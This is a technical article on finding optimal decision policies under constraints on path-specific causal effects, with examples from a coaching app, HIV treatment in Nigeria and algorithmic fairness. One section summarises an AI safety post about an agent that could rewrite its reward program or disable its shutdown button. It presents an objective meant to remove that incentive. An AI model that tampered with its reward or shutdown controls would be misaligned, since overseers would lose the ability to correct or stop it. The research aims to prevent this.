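# Optimizing decision policies subject to constraints on path-specific effects

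## Policies, causal graphs and effects along particular paths

A decision policy is a rule, possibly randomized, that maps what a decision maker knows about a case to an action, such as which drug a patient gets, whether a caseworker visits a family, or what an app sends its user. The aim is usually to find the policy with the highest expected payoff. But an action can raise the payoff through several causal paths, including some that the policy perhaps should not use. A drug may act on a virus and also change how faithfully patients take their pills. Race may affect a hiring decision directly as well as through qualifications. A recommender system may earn more clicks partly by changing what its users believe. Optimizing a policy subject to constraints on path-specific effects means finding the best policy that keeps the effect along such a path at a reference level or under a limit. The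 problem originated in medical statistics and algorithmic fairness, and it now also arises in the training of AI agents. Its vocabulary comes from causal inference, and one small example can illustrate most of it.

### A coaching app

An imaginary app coaches people who want to exercise more. It can send a user a standard message, a better exercise plan, or a message that plays on her guilt. She may then come to believe that she cannot cope without the app, in which case M = 1; otherwise M = 0. The operator's utility is d + 5M, where d is what the operator gains from the message regardless of her belief, and 5 is the additional gain if she holds the belief. The standard message is the *reference action*, the baseline for all comparisons below.

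| Action | d | Chance that M = 1 | Total value | Effect through the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard message (reference) | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Better exercise plan | 2 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Guilt message | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 3 |

The total values are averages: 0 + 5 × 0.2 = 1 for the standard message, 2 + 5 × 0.3 = 3.5 for the plan, and 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5 for the guilt message. An optimizer with no constraint therefore sends the guilt message. Apart from the belief, the guilt message is worth less than the plan (1 against 2), so its lead comes entirely from its effect on what the user believes. The last column measures this effect.

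### Graphs, potential outcomes and policy value

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the app's graph, the action A affects the utility Y both directly (A → Y) and through M (A → M → Y). A variable such as M, which lies on a causal path from the action to the outcome, is a *mediator*. The graph is a partial description of a structural causal model. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes such a model as giving each variable a function of its direct causes and of unrecorded background factors, together with a probability distribution over those factors. The graph shows only which variables enter which function, plus a two-headed arrow between any two variables that share an unrecorded cause. Each missing arrow is therefore an assumption. For example, leaving out a two-headed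 arrow between M and Y in the app's graph amounts to assuming that no hidden trait, such as anxiety, both disposes a user to the belief and changes her value to the operator by some other route.

The *potential outcome* Y(a) is the value Y would take if the action were a, regardless of the action actually taken. Each user of the app has three potential outcomes, one for each action, but only one is observed. The *policy value* is the expected utility if the policy were followed. For a policy π that picks actions at random with fixed probabilities, it is the average of the actions' values, weighted by those probabilities. For example, an app that sends the standard or the guilt message with equal probability has a value of 3. If the policy can use a user's characteristics, the probabilities depend on them, and the value is also averaged over the population.

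Records of past decisions do not give these values directly. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a clinic whose doctors give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and another to everyone else. Recovery also depends on age. When the one free parameter in their model is 0.2, nobody in the records recovers on the first treatment and a quarter recover on the second. But 40 per cent would recover if the clinic gave everyone the first treatment, and only 20 per cent if it gave everyone the second. The first treatment looks useless in the records because doctors gave it to the patients who were least likely to recover.

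### An outcome under two actions at once

A natural way to measure how much of the guilt message's value comes through the belief, M, is to keep each user's belief as it would have been under the standard message and change only the message's other effects. Fixing M at a single value for everybody would also block the route through the belief, but it would describe a different population, because a fifth of users come to hold the belief even under the standard message.

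The *nested counterfactual* Y(a, M(a')) expresses this as the outcome if the action were a while the mediator took the value it would have had under the reference action a'. The idea goes back to a 1992 paper by the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland. Pearl expressed it in terms of causal graphs in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), first presented at a conference in 2001. To show why the mediator's value matters, he describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if he gets a certain drug, which works only in the presence of aspirin. The drug has a direct effect if his aspirin intake is fixed at some positive dose, but none if his intake stays at zero, where it would have been without the drug. Pearl calls the first quantity a controlled effect and the second a natural one.

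The guilt message's own contribution is d = 1, and the belief occurs with the reference chance of 0.2, so E[Y(guilt, M(standard))] = 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. The full value is 5, so the effect through the belief is 5 − 2 = 3. The same subtraction for the exercise plan gives 3.5 − 3 = 0.5.

A second way to split the total is to keep the standard message and give users the beliefs that the guilt message would have produced. Expected utility is then E[Y(standard, M(guilt))] = 5 × 0.8 = 4, which is again 3 above the reference value of 1. The two splits give the same indirect effect here because utility is the sum of a message term and a belief term. They would differ if the guilt message produced extra utility only from users who held the belief. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) call the first the "total" indirect effect and the second the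 "pure" indirect effect. A constraint on an indirect effect has to specify which one it limits.

The same device works path by path when there is more than one mediator. A *path-specific effect* is the change in an outcome when a cause changes along chosen paths only and keeps its reference value along the others. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) describes the treatment as turned off along those other paths. Pearl stresses that this means switching paths, not freezing variables. If the effect of interest runs from X through Z and then W to Y, both Z and W must be free to change. The analyst therefore feeds the reference value of X into some of the model's equations and the new value into the rest. A *forbidden path* is one along which the policy maker wants to remove or limit such an effect.

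### When data can supply the number

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) notes that a fully specified causal model fixes the distribution of nested counterfactuals but does not by itself provide a formula for them in terms of available data or an experiment that would measure them. An effect is *identified* if one can compute it from the distribution of the available data under the stated causal assumptions.

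For a single mediator, with no hidden common causes, the formula is

E[Y(a, M(a'))] = Σₘ E[Y | A = a, M = m] × P(M = m | A = a').

The formula takes the average outcome among cases that got action a, separately for each value of the mediator, and weights these averages by how often each value occurs under the reference action. If background characteristics X influence the variables, we do this within each level of X and then average over X. In the app, recipients of the guilt message yield 1 if they do not form the belief and 6 if they do, and the reference weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the formula returns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2, as before. The data must include some recipients of the guilt message who do not form the belief, because otherwise there would be no outcomes to average for M = 0.

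The proof takes three steps, and Robins and colleagues explain what each requires. The first splits the expectation by the value of M(a'), which requires only the rules of probability. The second replaces the average of Y(a, m) among users with M(a') = m by its average among all users, which requires Y(a, m) to be independent of M(a'). The third replaces the potential outcomes by observed averages, which requires the ordinary assumption of no confounding.

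The middle step relates what a user would yield under one action to what she would believe under a different action, though no user ever receives both. Researchers call this a cross-world assumption. A trial that randomized both the action and the mediator could detect ordinary confounding, but it could not test this assumption. Robins and colleagues construct a case in which the assumption fails. Participants in a hypothetical trial of a drug for river blindness have access to a clinic that treats its side effects, and people outside the trial do not. Some people are readier than others to accept any treatment. Outside the trial, that readiness affects who takes the drug. Inside the trial, the drug is assigned at random, and readiness affects who uses the clinic. It does not distort the relation between drug and eyesight in either setting, so an experiment on trial membership and the drug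 would not reveal a problem. The formula still gives the wrong answer, because the same trait affects the mediator in one world and the outcome in the other.

Splitting the action itself sometimes avoids this problem. Robins and colleagues use the example of a nicotine-free cigarette. Suppose nicotine harms the heart only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins in smoke don't affect blood pressure. Then the outcome of smoking with blood pressure held at its non-smoking level is the same as the outcome of smoking nicotine-free cigarettes, and a trial can test the prediction once such cigarettes exist. The app's operator could try something similar if the guilt message had one part that gives advice and another that affects the belief, and if one could be sent without the other. Whether messages can be split this way is a substantive question that the algebra can't settle.

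The coaching example avoids most of this trouble because its utility function is known and additive, so the only unknown is the probability of the belief under each action, which an ordinary randomized experiment provides. Applications are rarely this simple, and in some graphs the path-specific effect cannot be identified at all, even with no hidden common causes.

### Three problems that look alike

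Writers use "optimal policies under path-specific constraints" for three different problems, which differ in what the policy maximizes and in which cause's effect the constraint limits. A firm can face all three. Suppose it decides whom to hire and how to word its offers, and that an offer with a one-day deadline wins more acceptances than one without a deadline, partly because it leads candidates to believe that no other employer will want them.

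**Holding the forbidden path at the reference.** This approach changes the objective to E[Y(π, M(a'))], which the policy π should maximize. In the app, the guilt message counts for 2 instead of 5. In the firm, the deadline gets credit for the acceptances it would win if candidates held the beliefs they would have after a plain offer. Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018), in *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways*, posed this problem for HIV treatment. They sought the drug with the best chemical effect for each patient, with adherence held at what it would be under a reference drug. Dolmatov, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes*, define a similar rule that fixes one of several mediators, but it requires a further and much stronger assumption about how the mediators relate.

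Changing the objective can change which action ranks first. *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Shrivastava, Kawakami and colleagues, 2026) compared ten advertisements from a data set of about three million impressions. The advertisement with the highest click rate had appeared in the top slot 23.7 per cent of the time. When slot visibility was held at its reference distribution, the top-ranked advertisement was one that had appeared there only 9.9 per cent of the time. This objective still allows an action to change the mediator, but leaves the resulting effect out of the action's score. A user who receives the guilt message still has a 0.8 chance of ending up with the belief.

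**Capping the action's effect along the forbidden path.** Another approach is to maximize total utility, E[Y(π)], subject to E[Y(π)] − E[Y(π, M(a'))] ≤ ε, where the *cap* ε is the largest permitted effect along the forbidden path. The guilt message now counts for its full 5 units of utility, but 3 units flow through the belief, compared with 0.5 for the exercise plan. The firm likewise counts every acceptance but limits how many may result from the candidates' fear. In a similar medical method, Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Policy learning under constraint*, maximize a health outcome while limiting how far the probability of an adverse event may rise above its level under the reference treatment. Their cap applies to the treatment's whole effect on the event. For the app, that would mean limiting the rise in the share of believers (0.1 for the plan, 0.6 for the guilt message)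 rather than the utility that flows through the belief.

**Limiting the effects of a sensitive attribute.** Here the restricted cause is a feature of the person, such as race or sex, rather than the action. The decision maker does not choose this feature, but it affects the decision. In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019) maximize expected utility while keeping the attribute's effects on both decisions and outcomes, along paths judged impermissible, between a lower and an upper limit. They consider setting both limits to zero the most relevant choice in practice. Their motivating example is a child-welfare hotline, where race must not directly affect whether a caseworker visits, though it may perhaps have an indirect effect through features that predict abuse.

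Most discussion of hiring belongs here. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) uses a graph in which gender affects the hiring decision through education and through a hobby that is a proxy for gender. It treats the first path as legitimate but not the second. Pearl had earlier interpreted an American court's test for employment discrimination as a natural direct effect. The test was whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same."

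In the app, the corresponding constraint would limit how much a user's sex affects which message she gets. An operator could satisfy it by sending the guilt message to everyone. Similarly, a firm could remove any influence of gender on its choice of candidates and still frighten all of them with a one-day deadline.

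## Maximizing a benefit while one path is held at a reference (2016 to 2018)

This approach holds the forbidden path at the reference and chooses the rule f, a function of a person's characteristics W, that maximizes E[Y(f(W), M(a'))]. In the coaching app, the chance of the belief then stays at its reference value of 0.2 whichever message the app sends, so every message scores d + 5 × 0.2. The standard message scores 1, the exercise plan 3 and the guilt message 2. The operator therefore sends the exercise plan and earns 3.5, rather than the 5 the guilt message would have earned.

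Utility here is the sum of a message term and a belief term, so the reference action adds the same amount to every score and cannot change the ranking. If the two terms interact, it can. Suppose the guilt message earned an extra 4 from users who hold the belief. It would score 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, still below the plan's 3. But if the standard message left half of all users with the belief, the guilt message would score 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 and the plan 2 + 5 × 0.5 = 4.5. Anyone who uses this objective therefore has to justify the reference action as well as the choice of path.

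Two lines of work led to the objective between 2016 and 2018. One began with AI systems that might tamper with their own controls, and the other with HIV patients who miss doses.

### An AI system that ignores a channel

*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Jessica Taylor, 2016), a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, formalized an idea from the researcher Chris Olah. It considers an AI system that could rewrite the program that determines its reward. A system that simply maximizes reward has a reason to do so. Taylor wanted a goal of the form "maximize utility, ignoring the effect through B", where B is the program's source code.

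The formula uses two copies of the action. One copy, A, comes from a probability distribution d and determines B. The other, A', comes from a distribution d' and determines the result C, together with the B that the first copy produced:

v_d(d') = E[U(C)], with A ~ d, B ~ P(B | do(A)), A' ~ d', C ~ P(C | do(A'), do(B)).

Here "do" marks a variable that someone sets rather than observes. A distribution d is optimal if no d' scores higher against the B that d produces. The comparison value for the channel therefore comes from the system's own behavior rather than from an outside reference action. An optimum is a kind of equilibrium, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists, though the system may have to randomize.

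Taylor illustrates this with a system that has a shutdown button and four options. It can shut down at once, press the button itself and then shut down, make ten paperclips (which leads humans to press the button), or destroy the button and make nine. If the button is not pressed, utility is the number of paperclips made. If it is pressed, utility is 10 if the system shut down at once, 5 if it pressed the button first, and 0 if it made paperclips.

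The agent never gains by tampering with the button under this objective. For any given state of the button, destroying it is no better than making ten paperclips, and pressing it is no better than shutting down. But neither of the two remaining options is optimal alone. If the agent always shuts down, the button stays up, and making paperclips would have been better. If it always makes ten paperclips, the button goes down, and shutting down would have been better. The agent therefore chooses between them with equal probability. The button then goes down half the time, so each option has an expected score of 0.5 × 10 = 5.

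The system would actually obtain a utility of zero. When it shuts down at once, the button stays up and there are no paperclips. When it makes ten, the button goes down and the paperclips add no utility. The score of 5 comes entirely from combinations that never occur, such as an immediate shutdown with the button down. A commenter on the post found a similar gap in a ten-step version of the game, where the solution has a score of 50/9 (about 5.6) but a real expected utility of 10/9 (about 1.1). The coaching app has no such gap. The exercise plan is the best message however likely the belief is, so the system always sends it, and Taylor's formula gives the plan its true value of 3.5.

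Another comment described a different problem. Suppose a fair coin decides whether humans will press the button, and the system sees the coin before it acts. Paperclips are useful only if the button is pressed, and staples only if it is not. The system cannot influence the button, so it would do best to make the product that the coin shows will be useful. But the formula draws the button's state independently of the coin the system saw, so the system makes whichever product is worth more, regardless of the coin. It therefore ignores evidence about the channel as well as opportunities to influence it. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor and Olah, suggests making B artificially independent of the action, and notes that B then needs a distribution that rests on some implicit distribution over actions. A reference action is one way to supply the distribution over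 actions.

### Drugs that work only if patients take them

HIV patients often miss doses, and some drugs are harder to keep taking than others, partly because they are more toxic. Treatment records therefore mix a drug's chemical effect with the effect of how consistently patients take it. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2018) introduced treatment rules that optimize the chemical effect alone, for settings where someone can control adherence but the only available data come from patients whose adherence varied. Nabi and colleagues, who credit the underlying theory to Ilya Shpitser and Eli Sherman, then developed ways to estimate such rules.

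Their central device attaches policies to the arrows of the causal graph. An ordinary policy sets the treatment, and everything downstream responds to that treatment. Here the arrow from the drug to the outcome carries the drug that the rule picks, f(W), and the arrow from the drug to adherence carries the reference drug a'. The outcome is Y(f(W), M(a', W), W), and its average is

Σ E[Y | A = f(w), M = m, W = w] × p(m | a', w) × p(w),

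summed over all values of w and m. This is the formula for a single mediator again, with a rule in place of a constant action. Both the outcome and the mediator depend on the same patient's characteristics. In the coin example, a system with this objective would follow the coin, because the coin would be part of W and would predict the button.

Dolmatov and colleagues later replaced each patient's own counterfactual mediator with a random draw from its distribution among similar patients, which removes the need for a cross-world assumption. Taylor's formula also uses a random draw, but does not condition it on what the system has observed.

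Letting the treatment depend on W makes the effect harder to compute from data. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* includes a graph in which the data identify E[Y(a, M(a'))] for a constant action a but not E[Y(f(W), M(a'))], because hidden causes connect W with both the mediator and the outcome. In general, computing the effect requires that the data suffice to predict the treatments' ordinary effects, and that no chain of hidden common causes join a variable that receives the policy's action to one that receives the reference action. If the second condition fails and the rule can be any function of W, no method can compute the effect without further assumptions.

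For HIV, the condition allows a hidden trait to affect a patient's health throughout treatment, but not both health and adherence. This is a demanding assumption because poverty, for example, could make patients sicker and make it harder for them to collect their pills. If the records omit poverty, the formula then gives the wrong answer.

Treatment also involves more than one decision. Let W₀ be the patient's condition at the start, W₁ after six months and W₂ after a year. Doctors choose a drug A₁ at the start and A₂ at six months, and M₁ and M₂ are adherence in the two periods. The expected value of W₂ is then the sum, over all histories, of

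E[W₂ | f₁, f₂, w₀, w₁, m₁, m₂] × p(m₂ | a₁', a₂', w₀, w₁, m₁) × p(w₁ | f₁, w₀, m₁) × p(m₁ | a₁', w₀) × p(w₀).

The factors for health contain the drugs that the rules f₁ and f₂ pick, and the factors for adherence contain the reference drugs. Adherence can still change under the policy, because the method blocks only the direct arrows from drugs to adherence. The factor for m₂ includes w₁, the patient's health at six months, which depends on the first drug. If a good drug makes patients feel better and they become careless about their pills, that effect stays in the calculation.

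### Fitting the rule to records

The direct approach is to estimate every factor in the formula and add up the terms, but the number of histories grows quickly with the number of decisions. Q-learning, a standard method for sequential decisions, avoids the sum by working backwards. At the last decision, a regression predicts the outcome for each combination of history and treatment, and the rule picks the treatment with the highest prediction. That prediction becomes the outcome in a regression for the previous decision, and the process repeats back to the first decision.

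Ordinary Q-learning would optimize the overall effect, because the adherence in the records is the adherence that the actual drugs produced. Nabi and colleagues instead define the regressions in an altered distribution, where doctors prescribe as they did in the records but patients adhere as they would on the reference drugs. Nobody can sample from this distribution, but the real records can imitate it if each patient counts with the weight

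p(M | a', H) / p(M | a, H),

where H is the patient's history, a the drug actually received and M the adherence actually observed. Patients whose adherence would be typical of the reference drug count for more, and the others for less.

The coaching app shows how the weights work. Under the guilt message, 80 per cent of users form the belief, compared with 20 per cent under the standard message. Believers therefore get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and non-believers a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The outcome is 6 for believers and 1 for non-believers, so the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.25 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 × 1 = 2, the same score as before. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a fifth of the users now carry four fifths of the weight. If a drug almost never produces the adherence that is usual on the reference drug, the estimate depends on a handful of patients.

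The weights are only as good as the model of adherence behind them. For a single decision, Nabi and colleagues give an estimator with some protection against such errors. It uses three models: one for which drug a patient gets, p(A | W); one for the mediator, p(M | A, W); and one for the expected outcome, written μ(A, M, W). Let η(W) be the prediction that the outcome and mediator models give together, Σₘ μ(f(W), m, W) × p(m | a', W). The estimate is the average over patients of

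η(W)
+ [1(A = a') / p(a' | W)] × {μ(f(W), M, W) − η(W)}
+ [1(A = f(W)) / p(f(W) | W)] × [p(M | a', W) / p(M | f(W), W)] × {Y − μ(f(W), M, W)},

where 1(...) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The second line uses patients who received the reference drug to correct errors in the mediator model. The third line uses patients who happened to receive the drug that the rule recommends, and corrects errors in the outcome model. If the mediator and outcome models are right, both corrections average out to zero, even with a wrong model of who gets which drug. More generally, the estimate converges to the true value if any two of the three models are right. Weighting alone would need correct models of both treatment and adherence.

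They also adapted G-estimation, which models a drug's effect relative to the reference drug while the mediator stays fixed. This version works only for a single decision.

### The study in Nigeria

Nabi and colleagues applied these methods to records of more than 50,000 previously untreated HIV patients in Nigeria who had enrolled in a treatment program before October 2010. Doctors put each patient on one of five standard drug combinations and saw them every six months. The analysis covers the two decisions made in the first year. The outcome is the logarithm of the CD4 count, a measure of how well the immune system is working. Adherence counted as good if a patient had drugs in hand on at least 95 per cent of days, and laboratory tests showed whether a drug was toxic.

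The main analysis held both adherence and toxicity at reference levels, and an additional analysis held only adherence. The table gives the estimated mean log CD4 count under the best rule of each kind, with 95% intervals. The mean in the records was 5.64 after a year and 5.54 after six months.

| Method | Adherence and toxicity held | Adherence alone held | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula, two decisions | 6.89 (5.76–7.10) | 6.78 (5.65–6.92) | 6.79 (5.68–6.90) |
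| Q-learning, two decisions | 7.34 (6.10–7.55) | 7.00 (4.82–7.19) | 6.89 (5.82–7.12) |
| Search over simple rules, one decision | 5.58 (5.54–5.62) | 5.56 (5.44–5.60) | 5.56 (5.55–5.58) |
| G-estimation, one decision | 5.62 (5.50–5.67) | 5.56 (5.55–5.58) | 5.79 (5.59–6.04) |

With two decisions, the path policies perform better than the overall policies in the main analysis. Nabi and colleagues suggest that some chemically stronger drugs are harder to take, so their advantage appears only when adherence is held fixed. But the intervals overlap almost completely, and under G-estimation the overall policies perform better. When only adherence is held fixed, the path policy no longer has any advantage under the full formula.

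The two-decision estimates are also large enough to warrant caution. A log count of 5.64 corresponds to about 280 cells per cubic millimeter and 7.34 to about 1,540, while the paper gives the normal range as 500 to 1,500. Q-learning thus predicts that better prescribing would have raised the typical patient's count from well below the normal range to above it within a year. The single-decision estimates imply counts between about 260 and 330. They concern an earlier date and a cruder choice between two groups of drugs, but this hardly explains such a large difference. Picking the treatment with the highest of several uncertain predictions tends to exaggerate the benefit, and the two-decision estimates involve such a choice at each step. The intervals also lack the corrections that this kind of selection can require.

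The rules are perhaps more informative than their estimated values. In the search over simple rules, a patient's drug group depended only on whether the initial CD4 count was below some threshold between 100 and 1,000. The best threshold was 250 for the overall effect and 550 for the path-specific effect, so the two rules disagree about every patient between those counts. In the Q-learning and full-formula analyses, the researchers drew decision trees to approximate the more complicated rules. With the full formula, past adherence appeared in the tree for the overall policy but not in the tree for the path policy. This makes sense because much of the variation in adherence comes from the drugs, and the altered distribution removes that variation.

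### What the clinic would get

Even with perfect estimates, a clinic could not decide which rule to adopt by comparing the path and overall columns. The overall column gives the predicted outcome if doctors follow the rule in the clinic as it is. The path column gives the predicted outcome if patients also took every drug as faithfully as they would take the reference drug and, in the main analysis, suffered no more toxicity than on that drug, but prescribing by the path rule does not bring this about.

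Two hypothetical drugs illustrate the difference. A strong drug adds 1.0 to the log CD4 count of patients who take it, but only 40 per cent do. A mild drug adds 0.6, and 90 per cent take it. With the mild drug as the reference, adherence is held at 90 per cent, so the strong drug scores 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9 and the mild one 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The path rule therefore selects the strong drug, even though in the clinic it adds only 0.4 on average, compared with 0.54 for the mild one.

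A clinic that used the rule would get its policy value, E[Y(f(W), M(f(W)))], here called the *deployed value*. The table's path columns instead give the *path value*, E[Y(f(W), M(a'))]. Nabi and colleagues did not report deployed values for their path policies, but by definition none can exceed the deployed value of the best overall rule from the same set. The paper's conclusion that path policies have better outcomes therefore applies only to the hypothetical world where adherence and toxicity are held fixed.

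The gap between the two values is a quantity of interest in itself. Rockwell, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized Treatment Rules*, split the advantage of a rule d over a reference rule r as follows:

V(d) − V(r) = {E[Y(d, M(r))] − V(r)} + {V(d) − E[Y(d, M(r))]}.

V is the deployed value, and E[Y(d, M(r))] is the path value. The first bracket is the rule's direct effect. The second is its indirect effect, which equals the gap between the deployed value and the path value. In the coaching app, this gap is the effect through the belief, which is 0.5 for the exercise plan and 3 for the guilt message.

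They applied the split to a trial of 140 patients with treatment-resistant high blood pressure. The rule assigned an intensive diet and exercise program to patients with above-average risk, and the reference rule gave everyone standard advice. The outcome was a score for executive function, the mental abilities used to plan and control actions. With aerobic fitness as the mediator, the rule's advantage was 3.76 points, of which 3.48 were direct and 0.28 went through fitness. The path value was therefore only slightly below the deployed value, and the interval for the gap included zero. Brain oxygenation and sleep quality accounted for even smaller shares. These figures apply only to one rule in one population. Rockwell and colleagues point out that a rule has no indirect effect if it never treats the people whose mediator would respond, even though the path exists for those people.

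There is still little evidence from real patients for whom the path made a large difference to the best rule. Dolmatov and colleagues tested their version of the path-specific rule only in simulations. In records of 311,474 kidney transplants, they looked instead for the best overall rule on whether to accept a kidney from a donor with hepatitis C. They estimated that the donor's infection affected survival almost entirely by routes other than rejection of the kidney, so holding rejection at a reference level would have changed little.

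Whether the gap counts against the objective depends on why the path is off limits. A doctor who cares about patients' health wants the deployed value, and can use the path rule only if the clinic also ensures adherence, for instance by having nurses watch patients take each dose. The app's operator may instead have decided that gains from a user's belief should not influence the choice of message. In that case, the objective is meant to leave out the 3 units that the guilt message gains through the belief, and researchers later used it to train AI agents for a similar reason. Leaving the effect through the belief out of the score does not limit it, so an operator who wants to limit it needs a cap.

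## Capping the effect along a forbidden path (from 2018)

Under a cap, the app's operator still counts every gain from a message, but may choose only policies whose effect through the user's belief stays within a limit. Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser developed this kind of constraint for predictions, rather than decisions, in *Fair Inference On Outcomes*. They define discrimination as an effect of a sensitive attribute on an outcome along impermissible paths, and require that effect to lie between two limits, ε₁ and ε₂. For example, when a construction firm hires, gender might be allowed to affect the decision through a test of strength, but not directly or through an applicant's number of children.

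### The nearest fair world

Historical records come from a distribution p in which the forbidden effect may be large. Nabi and Shpitser replace p with a "fair world" p*, the distribution closest to p among those that respect the limits. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(z) × log[p(z) / q(z)],

where the sum runs over all possible cases z. The divergence is zero if q equals p, and grows as q makes the cases that are common under p less likely. The fair world therefore departs from the records no more than the limits require.

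An analyst has only a sample from p. The usual way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters α that make the sample most probable. In a large sample, this also picks the version of the model with the smallest divergence from p. Nabi and Shpitser add the limits to this procedure:

maximize L(data; α) subject to ε₁ ≤ g(α) ≤ ε₂,

where L is the likelihood and g the estimated path effect. Setting both limits to zero removes the effect. A lower limit above zero would instead require one, which they propose as a formal account of affirmative action.

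New applicants come from p rather than p*, so the fitted model does not apply to them directly. Nabi and Shpitser therefore predict only from characteristics that have the same distribution under p and p*, and average over the others as they would occur in p*. This ignores some of what the firm knows about each applicant.

They tested the method on records of criminal defendants in Florida, predicting who would reoffend within two years. They allowed race to affect the prediction through prior convictions but not directly. In the unconstrained model, the direct effect of being African-American rather than Caucasian multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Limiting this factor to between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 per cent, while leaving race out of the model lowered it to 64.0 per cent.

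In a second data set, on the incomes of 48,842 people, the forbidden paths ran from gender to income directly and through marital status. The effect along these paths multiplied the odds of a high income by 3.16, and holding it within the same limits lowered accuracy from 82 to 72 per cent. Leaving out gender did not lower accuracy, but the model could still use marital status. All these accuracy figures are based on recorded outcomes that may reflect discrimination, so a fair model should be expected to score lower.

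A constraint can also appear to hold when it does not. In a simulation with a true direct effect of about 3, Nabi and Shpitser deliberately used a wrong model of the outcome and constrained its estimate of the effect to between −0.5 and 0.5. A more robust estimator then gave an estimate of 3.07, so the constraint had not reduced the effect.

### The best policy under a cap

For decisions, the quantity to maximize is utility rather than likelihood. Suppose a policy makes one decision per person, and chooses action a with probability π(a | x) for someone with characteristics x. Let v(a, x) be the expected utility of the action for such people and e(a, x) its effect along the forbidden path, E[Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | X = x]. The problem is then to

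maximize Σ p(x) × π(a | x) × v(a, x) subject to Σ p(x) × π(a | x) × e(a, x) ≤ ε,

with both sums over all x and a. A policy that randomizes between two actions has the average of their values and the average of their effects, so both sums are linear in the probabilities π(a | x). This makes the problem a linear program, which standard software can solve.

The solution has a simple form. For some number λ ≥ 0, called a Lagrange multiplier, the best policy gives each person the action with the highest

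v(a, x) − λ × e(a, x),

and needs to randomize only where actions tie. The multiplier is a price on the forbidden effect. If the unconstrained optimum already respects the cap, the price is zero. Otherwise it is the price at which the policy's effect equals ε. No permitted policy can then do better. A rival with a higher value would need a larger effect to avoid beating the policy on value minus price times effect, and the cap rules that out.

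In the coaching app, the standard message has a value of 1 and no effect through the belief. The exercise plan has a value of 3.5 and an effect of 0.5 through the belief, and the guilt message has a value of 5 and an effect of 3. The best policy depends on the cap as follows.

| Cap ε | Best policy | Value | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Standard message always | 1 | 5 or more |
| 0.25 | Exercise plan half the time, otherwise standard message | 2.25 | 5 |
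| 0.5 | Exercise plan always | 3.5 | 0.6 to 5 |
| 1 | Guilt message a fifth of the time, otherwise exercise plan | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 or more | Guilt message always | 5 | 0 |

With a cap of 0.25, the penalty is 5 per unit of effect. The guilt message scores −10, while the standard message and the plan both score 1, because 3.5 − 5 × 0.5 = 1 for the plan. Sending the plan half the time and the standard message otherwise produces an effect of exactly 0.25. With a cap of 1, the penalty is 0.6 per unit, and the plan and the guilt message tie at 3.2. If the operator sends the guilt message with probability q and the plan otherwise, the effect is 0.5 + 2.5q, which reaches 1 at q = 0.2.

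Setting λ to 1 gives the objective that holds the path at its reference. An action's score is then E[Y(a, M(a'))], its total value minus everything it gains through the belief, and the scores are again 1, 3 and 2. At λ = 0.6, the operator keeps 40 per cent of the credit for gains through the belief. At λ = 5, each unit gained this way lowers the score by a net 4.

Whenever a cap rules out the unconstrained optimum, the best policy has an effect equal to the cap. Suppose the exercise plan has an effect of 0.5 and an operator sets the cap at 1 to leave room for error. The optimal policy then sends guilt messages to some users until the average effect reaches 1. This raises the value from 3.5 to 3.8, but the users who get the messages face the full effect of 3. The operator should therefore set the cap at a level of influence they would accept as the actual result, without adding a safety margin.

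This also makes errors in the estimated effects more serious. If the guilt message's true effect is 3.5 instead of 3, the policy for a cap of 1 has an effect of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 1.1. *Constrained Stochastic Policy Targeting under Heterogeneous Partial Interference* (2026) addresses this problem for treatments that also affect people other than the recipient. Its method tightens the estimated constraint by a margin, because sampling error can make a forbidden policy look permissible. For predictors, *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) gives large-sample theory for estimated fairness limits, as long as they are linear in the predictor's coefficients.

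An alternative to capping the effect is to subtract a fixed penalty for each unit of it. Dolmatov and colleagues allow for this in their treatment rules by subtracting a known cost that can depend on the mediator, such as the expense of treating a side effect. This makes sense if someone can put a value on a unit of the effect, but it gives poor control over the effect's size. In the app, a penalty of 0.59 leads the operator to send everyone the guilt message, with an effect of 3, and a penalty of 0.61 leads the operator to send everyone the exercise plan, with an effect of 0.5.

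Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues instead try a range of multipliers, which set the penalty on adverse events. Their algorithm computes a policy for each multiplier and keeps the one with the highest estimated value among those that meet their cap on adverse events. If no policy meets the cap, the algorithm recommends treating nobody. In their policies, the probability of treatment rises gradually with its estimated benefit, which makes the optimization easier than a sharp switch would.

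### Zero or a tolerance

A cap of zero is easy to justify when it applies to the effect of race on a decision. It is much more restrictive when it applies to the effects of the action itself, because most useful actions have some effect on what people believe. In the app, a cap of zero excludes the exercise plan, although only a seventh of the plan's value comes from making users more dependent on the app. That leaves only the standard message, which has a value of 1.

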